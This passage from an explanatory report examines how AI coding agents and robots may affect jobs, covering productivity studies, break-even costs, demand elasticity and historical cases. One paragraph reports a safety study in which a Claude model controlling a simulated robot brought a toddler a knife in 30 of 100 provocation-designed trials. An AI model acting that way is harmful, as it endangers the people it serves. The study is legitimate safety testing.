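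Most of these tests score an agent working alone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's merged *pull requests* within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. Developers had AI coding tools with no spending limits.

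The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the company introduced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew further with use.

He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. From this comparison, they attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, for example through better models or automated reviewers, because it reached all developers at about the same time. They therefore estimate AI's effect at 1.5 to 2.09 times.

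Even the lower end is uncertain. Two stricter methods give average effects of 14% and 18% from starting to use AI, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers believe these methods miss gains that build up with use. That is reasonable, but heavy users might have become more productive without AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. The gain was 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% (not statistically significant) in code from before 2022, so a company with an old system might benefit much less.

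The company now had about three times as many pull requests, but only 50% more reviewers. Automated reviews filled part of the gap, rising from 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But the reversal rate wouldn't reveal code that works today and that nobody will understand in two years.

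People may also have to check the comments that automated reviewers produce. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. Interviews suggest that people use AI for reviewing because they have too much to review, but the study doesn't show that AI eliminates the excess work.

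Open-source AI projects show a similar shift, at least among the heaviest users of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-written pull requests was 8 percentage points lower, but the difference vanished when contributors were weighted equally, so a few prolific people seem to account for it. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from contributors the paper classed as operating fleets of agents.

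### More code is not the same as more finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper estimate, each release now involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Downloads didn't rise to match. Some of the extra activity may improve products without producing a new release, but much of it could be code that people discard or that is waiting for a decision, a review or a customer.

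Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code its staff contributed in September. This figure measures who produced the code, so it doesn't show how much of the developers' work Claude did. If an engineer spends a morning working out what is wrong, asks Claude for a 50-line fix and spends an hour testing it, the engineer has done most of the work even though Claude wrote all the code.

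Anthropic's overall speed is a better guide to how much the tools help. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

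A doubling is fast for a research company but modest compared with the 90% of code that AI writes, because writing code is only part of the work. If a team spends 40% of its time writing code and AI makes that part instantaneous, the other 60% still takes as long as before, so the team works only 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6).

### When is an agent cheaper than a worker?

An agent that often fails can still save money if its attempts are cheap and its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a change to a program takes a developer 5 hours at $60 an hour, or $300. An agent attempting the same change might read 2 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and write 200,000, which would cost $24 at the Fable 5.2 prices in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That is realistic, since developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were spending about $19 on Claude Code per pull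 request in April 2026.

The developer then checks the agent's work, and does the job from scratch if the agent has failed:

expected cost = agent's cost + cost of checking + (1 − success rate) × cost of the worker doing it

This comes to less than the worker's cost when:

success rate > (agent's cost + cost of checking) ÷ cost of the worker doing it

If checking takes an hour, the agent has to succeed more than 28% of the time ($84 ÷ $300). The threshold rises quickly if it takes longer.

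| Time to check one attempt | Success rate at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 18% |
| 1 hour | 28% |
| 2 hours | 48% |
| 3 hours | 68% |
| 4 hours | 88% |

Checking time affects the threshold more than the model's price does. With an hour of checking, making the agent free would lower the threshold from 28% to 20%, while halving the checking time would lower it to 18%. The thresholds in the table are slightly too high, because colleagues would also spend some time reviewing a person's work. For very small tasks, though, the model's price can matter a great deal. Few people would pay $24 for an agent to save ten minutes, and Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 already costs too much for many tasks.

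If the agent succeeds half the time and its work takes an hour to check, the average cost per task is $234, a saving of 22%. The developer still spends 3.5 hours per task instead of 5, with one hour spent checking the agent's work and an average of 2.5 hours redoing failed tasks. Using an agent can therefore save a company money well before the agent can replace the developer.

Retrying a failed task can waste money. METR's results for GPT-5 show that a model may fail at some tasks every time, so it makes sense for a person to take over after a failure or two. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, retrying wouldn't change the break-even point, because the average cost per success would be $84 divided by the success rate.

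The same rule gives a rough budget for freelance work. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth about $600 on average. At a 16.1% success rate, trying an agent first pays off only if running it and checking the result cost less than about $97 in total. That could be enough for a logo, which a client can judge at a glance, but probably not for an architectural model that someone has to measure room by room.

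All this assumes the checker catches every mistake. Suppose instead that one failed attempt in ten slips through and costs the company $5,000, and that the developer never makes such mistakes. With an hour of checking, the agent would have to succeed about 72% of the time to break even, up from 28%. Companies can reduce the cost of checking by reading less of what AI writes, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, but more mistakes then get through. A mistake could easily cost $5,000 in a payroll system, but rarely would in a restaurant's booking form.

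## Does automating most of an occupation's tasks eliminate the occupation?

Automation has taken over many tasks since 1950 but has eliminated very few occupations. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But an occupation can survive with far fewer people in it. How many remain depends on how much more customers buy when automation lowers prices, and on whether some necessary part of the work still needs a person. The number of software developers has kept growing since 2022, but that doesn't show what would happen if AI could do nearly all of their work.

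### What "eliminate" can mean

A forecast that AI will eliminate an occupation can mean that fewer people will work in it, that its workers will do different work under the same title, or that nobody will do it for a living. These outcomes look different in official statistics.

| Outcome | What the statistics would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer workers | Headcount falls but stays well above zero, and the list of tasks changes little | Production workers in US steel: more than 500,000 in 1958, 100,000 in 2011 |
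| A changed job under the same title | Headcount may barely move, while tasks, advertised requirements or pay change | Bank tellers after cash machines arrived |
| Disappearance | Headcount falls to almost nothing, and the census eventually drops or merges the category | Elevator operators |

Headcounts can also mislead when companies relabel jobs, as some may have done with programmers and software developers.

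An occupation can also disappear without being automated. Telegraph operators lost their jobs because people stopped sending telegrams, which Bessen counts as obsolescence. Nobody could have predicted this by measuring how many of the operators' tasks a machine could do. Narayanan and Kapoor see something similar at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It laid off staff because AI reduced demand for the site, although AI didn't take over their work.

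### How automation can create jobs and then destroy them

A simple model shows why the number of jobs can rise for a long time before it falls. Suppose that a unit of software costs 1 to make, all of it developers' labor. AI then takes over some of the work. People still do a share r of the original labor, and the AI costs c per unit. If companies pass all their savings on to customers, the price is r + c. With a demand elasticity of e:

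employment relative to the start = r × (r + c)^(−e)

In the formula, r is the labor in each unit, and the rest is the number of units sold. The table assumes that AI costs 0.05 per unit, or 5% of the original price. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe the software industry.

| Share of the labor people still do | Price | Employment if e = 0.5 | Employment if e = 1.2 | Employment if e = 1.5 |
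|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (before AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

In the last column, halving the labor per unit cuts the price by 45%, and customers buy 2.45 times as much, so employment rises by 23%. When each unit needs only a tenth of the original labor, employment is 72% higher than before AI.

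Employment then falls as automation continues. When people's share of the work drops from 10% to 1%, each unit needs 90% less labor, but the price falls by only 60% because the cost of the AI hasn't changed. Sales rise about fourfold, but they would have to rise tenfold to keep everyone employed. Employment grows only while the elasticity of demand multiplied by labor's share of the price is greater than 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, labor must make up more than two thirds of the price, which in this example means people must do more than a tenth of the original work.

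If demand is inelastic (e below 1), that product can never exceed 1, so employment falls from the start. Customers buy more as the price drops, but never enough to make up for the labor saved.

The model makes several assumptions:

- Companies pass on all their savings.
- The AI costs the same per unit however much of the work it does.
- Demand elasticity stays the same at every price, and customers respond immediately.
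- Developers' pay doesn't change, and developers do whatever work is left.
- Nothing else affects demand, such as rising incomes or a new kind of device.

The first assumption matters a great deal. If customers receive only half the savings when AI halves the labor, the price falls to 0.775 instead of 0.55, and employment drops by 27% instead of rising by 23%. Recent consumer prices don't show savings being passed on. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) report in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note, that this category made an unprecedented contribution to the rise in core inflation between November 2025 and March 2026. But this is weak evidence about software prices in general, because the note is about how the index measures these prices and much of what developers make is for businesses.

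The assumption of a constant AI cost is probably wrong too. *Labor and Capital Allocation in Agentic Software Production*, a LessWrong post, argues that beyond some point each further step of automation costs more, and that most medium and large companies would lose money by automating the whole process with current models. Suppose cutting people's share from 10% to 1% raised the cost of AI from 0.05 to 0.20. The price would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, so no sensible company would do it, and employment would stay near its peak until the models improved.

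Customers also need time to respond. Amodei's idea is that people will expand the 10% of a job that AI leaves them. In the model, this keeps everyone employed only if the elasticity is at least about 1.2. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei also said AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause "big disruption".

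By contrast, Bessen's 2018 paper concludes that faster progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. Both conclusions can be right over different periods. Suppose AI halves the labor needed within a year, but customers take several years to find new uses for cheap software. If the elasticity is 0.5 at first and 1.5 eventually, employment drops by a third before rising to 23% above its original level. By then, many of the people who lost their jobs in the first year would probably have left the occupation.

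### How elastic is demand for software?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider demand for software highly elastic. They point out that people can eat only so much food, so mechanization cut the number of farm jobs, whereas the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold. A modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code. They also see people using AI to make small, single-purpose programs that nobody would have paid a developer to write.

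The best figures for the view that automation need not eliminate an occupation come from Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, a Boston University report. It puts the number of US software developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% from 2022 to 2025, while total software output, adjusted for inflation, has grown about 9.3% a year. Bessen concludes that demand has been elastic enough for productivity gains to create jobs, though he cautions that the recent series is short. Crane and Soto found slower growth, but their figures cover a wider group of coding occupations, so the two findings are compatible.

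If prices fell as fast as productivity rose, dividing 9.3 by 6.0 or 3.9 gives an elasticity between 1.6 and 2.4, but this can't show that elastic demand was the reason the number of developers grew. The ratio is greater than 1 whenever output grows faster than output per developer, which is true whenever the number of developers grows.

Smartphones, cloud computing and higher incomes would have increased demand for software even at constant prices. If they accounted for, say, 5 percentage points of the 9.3% annual growth, the remaining 4.3 points would imply an elasticity between 0.7 and 1.1. At the bottom of that range, automation reduces employment from the start. These totals don't reliably show how much of the growth came from lower prices.

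The price of software is uncertain too. According to Fleming (2024), the official US index for business software fell 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022, and this may understate the decline by 4.4 percentage points a year. If spending on software grew 7.5% a year, the crude elasticity would be about 5 with the official index and about 2 with the corrected one. The official index is based largely on license prices and programmers' wages, with an adjustment for productivity, so any estimate of developers' productivity that relies on it is partly circular.

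Evidence from app stores suggests that demand for consumer software may be close to its limit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that apps compete for people's limited attention, while companies still have many processes they could run with software. The distinction is reasonable, but the case for elastic demand then depends on business software, and none of these studies measures how its buyers respond to price. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) rightly says that higher productivity alone doesn't determine whether demand will grow more than proportionally.

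Even a good estimate might not stay accurate for long. Bessen's 2018 paper estimated how the elasticity of demand changed for three manufactured goods.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

People buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let many families afford a second set of clothes, and further price drops let them afford curtains. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted, and lower prices barely increased sales. During the 19th century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption rose 100-fold, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers. By 2011, the US industry making woven fabric from cotton and artificial fibers employed about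 16,000 production workers, down from more than 300,000 in 1958, though imports caused some of that decline.

Employment in software could therefore fall for two reasons. Customers might run out of uses for more software, as they did with cloth, or people's share of the work might become so small that cheaper software no longer supports many jobs. In his 2026 report, Bessen accepts that either could end the growth in developer jobs, but he doubts that a 50% rise in productivity would do it, since output per developer has risen 150% since 2003 while employment grew. That rise took 22 years, however, and AI could bring the next 50% much sooner.

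### Bank tellers, telephone operators and travel agents

Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. Their number rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Between 1990 and 2010, the number of cash machines grew from about 100,000 to about 400,000, according to data collected by Bessen and discussed in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Bessen argues that each branch needed fewer tellers and became cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling other services. States and Congress contributed to the growth too, by relaxing limits on where banks could open branches.

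The number of tellers has since fallen. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts just over 340,000, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010, and reports that job postings have dropped by almost two thirds. Its figures imply fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010, so they aren't directly comparable with Michigan's. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the decline to smartphones. Cash machines did part of a teller's job but left customers with reasons to visit a branch, and smartphone banking removed most of those reasons. Oks warns against taking comfort from the early part of this history.

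Telephone operators fared much worse. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) describes how AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, letting callers dial numbers themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *Automation and the Plight of Young Workers*, reports that once a city adopted dialing, the number of young women who became operators immediately dropped by 50 to 80% and never recovered. Connecting a dialed call took almost no human labor, so growing demand for calls couldn't save the job.

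Young women who reached working age after telephone operation was automated were as likely to have jobs as before. More of them became secretaries or did service work, including some new kinds of work. The women who were already operators suffered most. Feigenbaum and Gross found that ten years later, these women were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or not working. With AI, employers have so far mainly cut hiring, which protects people already in the job and hurts newcomers.

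AT&T took nearly a century to automate even the narrow task of connecting telephone calls, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T didn't start adopting it widely until the late 1910s. Operators had once been more than half of the company's workforce, and nearly everything else the company did depended on how they worked. AT&T had to change both its organization and the switches to make them work together, and even then the switches were profitable only in larger markets. Software agents are easier to install than telephone exchanges, but a large company that wants to replace developers with them may also have to reorganize its work.

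The United States had almost 270,000 travel agents in 1990, and more than four in five of those jobs have since disappeared, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*. People kept traveling, but websites let them book their own flights and hotels. Typists lost much of their work in a similar way, when managers got computers and started writing their own letters.

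The share of tasks automated doesn't explain these differences well. Bank tellers kept their jobs while customers still needed someone at the branch, and many lost them when customers could bank without going there. Dialing and online booking let customers bypass telephone operators and travel agents from the start.

Developers might face the same problem if a restaurant owner could describe a booking system to an AI and get one that works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that most such attempts will still need a professional. They note that the inventors of the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL also hoped that ordinary people would write their own programs, and that this never happened. But those languages required users to learn a formal notation, and AI doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the real barrier is the ability to make good decisions and take responsibility for them.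 Their argument is convincing for a payroll system, but less so for a booking form the owner can test in five minutes.

### Why pay can rise while jobs disappear

Partial automation also changes who is qualified for the remaining work. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 |
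|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

For accounting clerks, computers took over basic bookkeeping and left the harder work of solving problems and making decisions. Fewer people could do that work, so pay rose. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more skilled tasks, such as calculating prices, and left counting stock and filling shelves. Many more people could do those tasks, so the occupation grew while pay fell.

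Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks that each of 303 occupations had lost or gained. They rated the expertise in each task by the vocabulary of its description, assuming that rare words tied to one specialist field indicate expert work. In occupations that lost their less expert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment tended to fall relative to the economy as a whole. The reverse happened in occupations that lost their more expert tasks. Apart from the effect of expertise, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

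This explanation concerns the supply of qualified workers, whereas the model of cheaper software concerns demand. Autor and Thompson's model assumes demand elasticity is greater than 1. They acknowledge that if it isn't, employment of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because companies needed only so much bookkeeping.

The effect of automation on developers depends on whether writing code is the more expert part of the job. If AI takes over routine coding and leaves design and checking, fewer people will qualify and those who do should earn more. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes this as a process that "winnows out less expert workers", which fits the fall in junior employment. But if AI takes over difficult programming and leaves work that people can learn in a few weeks, more people could become developers and pay would fall. Coders' average wages show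 no break in trend since 2022, so there is no clear sign of either outcome yet. Stable or rising pay is also poor evidence that an occupation is safe, since accounting clerks' pay rose 39% while almost a third of their jobs disappeared.

### Will some part of the job always need a person?

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, states that when machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the remaining steps rises, but when they take over the whole task, it falls. People who expect software development to survive as an occupation and people who expect full automation can both accept this, and they agree about much of this history. They disagree about whether some necessary part of software development will always need a person.

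Narayanan and Kapoor expect software work to keep needing people even as AI automates more of it. They compare the work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, carrying out the plan, and delivering a product that people can answer for. AI has compressed the middle layer, but they think the outer two resist automation for reasons that better models won't remove. Someone has to weigh users' needs against the company's priorities, and someone has to understand the system well enough to be accountable for it. As AI becomes able to make some decisions, they expect people to move on to harder ones, because software keeps getting more complex.

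Earlier research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Even if AI did all of that for free, people would still do 39% to 91% of the original work. In the illustrative model, that is far from the point where employment starts to fall if demand elasticity is 1.5. But agents already help with testing and debugging too, so they could take over more than coding.

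*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives some statistical support for the sandwich. It estimates an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25. This measures how readily companies replace one with the other, and is distinct from demand elasticity. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to developers' time, companies increase their use of AI relative to developers' time by only about 2.5%. When substitution is this weak, cheap AI mostly makes human work the bottleneck. However, the estimate comes from tools that still needed a lot of supervision, and an AI that could do the whole job would be much easier to substitute for a person.

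Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, expect such an AI to arrive eventually. They founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in this view. They don't think writing all the code is enough to replace software engineers. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, have long produced nearly all machine code, yet the number of software engineers still grew. They expect planning, testing and coordination to keep people employed for a while, but argue that AI can learn these too if it trains on realistic enough versions of the job. They think software engineering may be among the first office jobs AI starts to automate and among the last it fully automates.

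The forum post *Learning (more) from horse employment history* makes a similar case from history. For centuries, inventions such as canals made horses more productive, and people found more work for them. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly everything they did, and demand collapsed. In 1915, a tractor sales booklet still said that farms would always need some horses. The analogy shows that demand can fall after a long rise when a general substitute appears, but it isn't evidence that AI will be one.

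Evidence from the past few years can't show which of these views is right, because both predict that developers keep their jobs while AI does only part of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's layoff figures have the same limitation. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said yes. By late May 2026, one had said yes, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may be underreporting, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, but even an accurate count would only reflect the effects of the AI available at the time.

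The argument about decisions is weaker than the one about accountability. It depends on people being better than AI at the harder decisions that come next. If AI were better at those too, companies that insisted on human judgment would lose business to those that didn't. But the law can require a person to be accountable, as it does for company audits.

But a rule like that protects the occupation more than the number of jobs in it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. The operator is responsible for every load but can lift what used to take dozens of laborers. If one engineer could be responsible for the work of 50 of today's developers, demand for software would have to grow 50-fold to keep everyone employed.

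## Would better robots expose physical jobs as well?

Capable, affordable robots would expose much physical work to automation, but most robots on sale in late 2026 are too slow, unreliable or expensive to replace people. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do about three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. Driverless taxis have progressed furthest, with about 4,000 Waymo vehicles carrying passengers in American cities.

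### How robots would widen exposure

Better robots would most directly affect jobs that are mainly physical. A robot that could pick up and pack any parcel could do most of a warehouse packer's work, just as a driverless car does most of a taxi driver's.

Robots could also expose jobs that are only partly physical. The argument for automating computer work doesn't cover a nurse who writes notes but also turns patients in bed, or a field engineer who uses a laptop to find a fault and then replaces the broken part. AI can already help with the notes and the fault-finding. If robots could turn patients and replace parts, these jobs would lose much of their protection from automation, though licensing rules and patients' wishes would still favor a human nurse.

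Finally, robots could take jobs that displaced office workers would otherwise move into. The physical jobs that newcomers can enter fastest, such as driving and warehouse work, are the ones Anthropic rates as highly exposed to today's robots. Nursing and general repair are much less exposed, but they take longer to learn. An accountant who loses their job at 50 could start delivering parcels next month, but would need years to become a nurse.

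### A job that is 60% computer work

Suppose a company has 100 field engineers who service hospital scanners. Each spends 24 hours a week at a computer, reading error logs, ordering parts and writing reports, and 16 hours on site replacing parts. The table shows how many engineers the company would need to do the same amount of servicing.

| | Computer work left per original job (hours) | Physical work left per original job (hours) | Engineers needed |
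|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 24 | 16 | 100 |
| AI does 80% of the computer work | 4.8 | 16 | 52 |
| Robots do half of the physical work | 24 | 8 | 80 |
| Both | 4.8 | 8 | 32 |
| AI does all of the computer work, without robots | 0 | 16 | 40 |

Without robots, the company needs at least 40 engineers, however good the AI gets. Robots alone cut the number of engineers by 20%, from 100 to 80, but once AI has taken over most of the computer work, the same robots cut it by 38%, from 52 to 32. If hospitals bought more servicing because it was cheaper, the company would need more engineers than these figures show.

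The table probably overstates what a half-capable robot would save. Somebody still has to drive to the hospital to do the other half of the physical work, and that person might as well do all of it. But the 40 jobs that remain without robots could get worse. If AI finds the fault and tells a technician which part to replace, the company may no longer need trained engineers and could pay less.

### How robots learn

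Older industrial robots repeat movements an engineer has programmed. This works well when every car door arrives in the same place, but not in an unfamiliar kitchen. Newer robots increasingly use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements.

According to *HarnessPAI* (2026), nearly all recent models of this kind have two parts. One is a vision-language model, already trained on images and text. Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink", it recognizes the cup and the sink. The other, the *action head*, turns this into a short series of movements, often by starting with random ones and refining them until they resemble those in its training data. The robot carries out the movements, looks again and repeats the process.

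The training data for these movements comes mainly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint movements, and the model learns to predict the movements from the images. But a small mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another.

Simulation provides far more practice at skills such as balance. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained its balance and movement controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments running at once. It varied the conditions so that the controller would also cope with real floors and real robots, which never quite match a simulation. Another part of the system uses input from the cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint positions to control the whole body.

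Robots can also improve by practicing real tasks while people correct them. In late 2025, the startup Physical Intelligence reported that this training had more than doubled the rate at which its robots completed some of their hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

Progress in general-purpose AI models may carry over to robots more directly than it used to. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the best specialized robot models at handling objects. If that result holds more widely, forecasts based on the slow progress of earlier robots could underestimate how fast robots will improve.

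### Why physical work is harder than code

Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but there is no comparable archive of robot movements. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. A thousand people steering robots day and night would need a century to record that many hours of movement. Videos of people doing chores may supply some of the missing data, although they don't show how hard someone is gripping a plate.

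Grip matters most with soft or irregular objects. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots learning to separate two pieces of fabric, which stretch if the robot grips too hard and slip away if it grips too gently. Even tightening a screw is difficult. The engineer Tan Dapeng points out in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report on humanoids in factories, that the robot has to line up the thread first, and that experienced mechanics adjust the angle by hand when a nut is slightly out of shape.

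Robots also have to be far more reliable than coding agents, because a developer can rerun a failed program but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage. A robot that packs 200 parcels an hour and gets 99% of them right makes 16 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. If each mistake stops the line until somebody fixes it, the company still needs a person nearby. At 99.9%, there are fewer than two mistakes per shift, and one person could look after many robots.

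Finally, robots can hurt people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first describing each situation in text and then having the model control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. But in 30 of 100 simulations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife, often a sign that a model hasn't correctly interpreted its surroundings. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The results show that good behavior in conversation is weak evidence that a model can safely control a robot.

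### Unfamiliar homes

The best test of a household robot is whether it works in a home it has never seen. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this kind of generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. The model it describes cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time in homes that were not in its training data. The company's later π0.7 model can make a robot fold laundry even if the training data didn't show that robot folding laundry.

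Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model more than doubled other leading models' average performance on a test of unfamiliar situations. This is a relative improvement, so a robot using the model could still fail most of the time if the other models' success rates were low.

Figure's results are easier to interpret. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior. The difference suggests that recordings of people can make up for much of the shortage of robot data. But Figure ran the test itself, and few people would pay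 for a cleaner that failed to finish almost half its tasks.

*WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks and counted a task as a success only if the system met the full goal without breaking any of the task's constraints. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 13 tasks, or 22%.

Even a high success rate wouldn't show what a model has learned about physical objects. A robot might fold towels in a new home because it has learned how cloth behaves, or because the towels resemble those in its training data. *Position* (2026) argues that current tests can't distinguish between these two explanations. This matters for jobs because a robot that depends on familiar objects would need new training for each workplace.

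### Factories and warehouses

Humanoid robots do some real factory work, but usually only one simple step. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that Figure's robots contributed to more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant, which now has 40 robots of a newer model. The original robots only loaded metal parts for welding, one of many steps in making a car.

The Chinese company Aitu is developing a humanoid robot for clothing factories. Its chief executive told 潮新闻 that the prototype works at only 20 to 30% of a person's speed and can handle only simple loading and unloading. At a trade fair, the prototype took ten seconds to bring a piece of fabric to the table. The same report describes robots at a Zeekr car factory that had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Companies usually gave this reason when they turned down the reporter's requests to visit. Carmakers elsewhere still find people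 faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that humanoid shipments have quadrupled this year, but that most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how many workers these robots might be replacing.

Robots don't need to look human to take over physical work, so slow progress on humanoids is poor evidence that warehouse jobs are safe. In July 2025, Amazon said it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and many of these are wheeled machines that move shelves. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) quotes Travis Kalanick, the Uber co-founder who now runs an industrial AI company, as saying that humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments", while industry needs machines built for one job. Kalanick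 sells such machines, but his argument is reasonable. A packing machine doesn't need legs, and a company with a million identical boxes to fill can afford to design a machine for them.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides the best evidence of robots doing a job in public without a person on board. By September 2026 it was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator's data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which raises the cost of each paid trip.

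Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter without a driver, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which shows that the technology works in the cities it covers. At that rate, it drives only about 0.006% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, so it can't yet have had much effect on driving jobs nationally. A bigger fleet also needs remote operators, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), so some of the work moves elsewhere.

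### Company targets

News reports often mix what robots have done with what companies hope to do. The Waymo figures below come from Stumpf and from DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026), the Tesla figures from Palihapitiya, and the Aitu figures from 潮新闻.

| Company | Achieved so far | Target |
|---|---|---|
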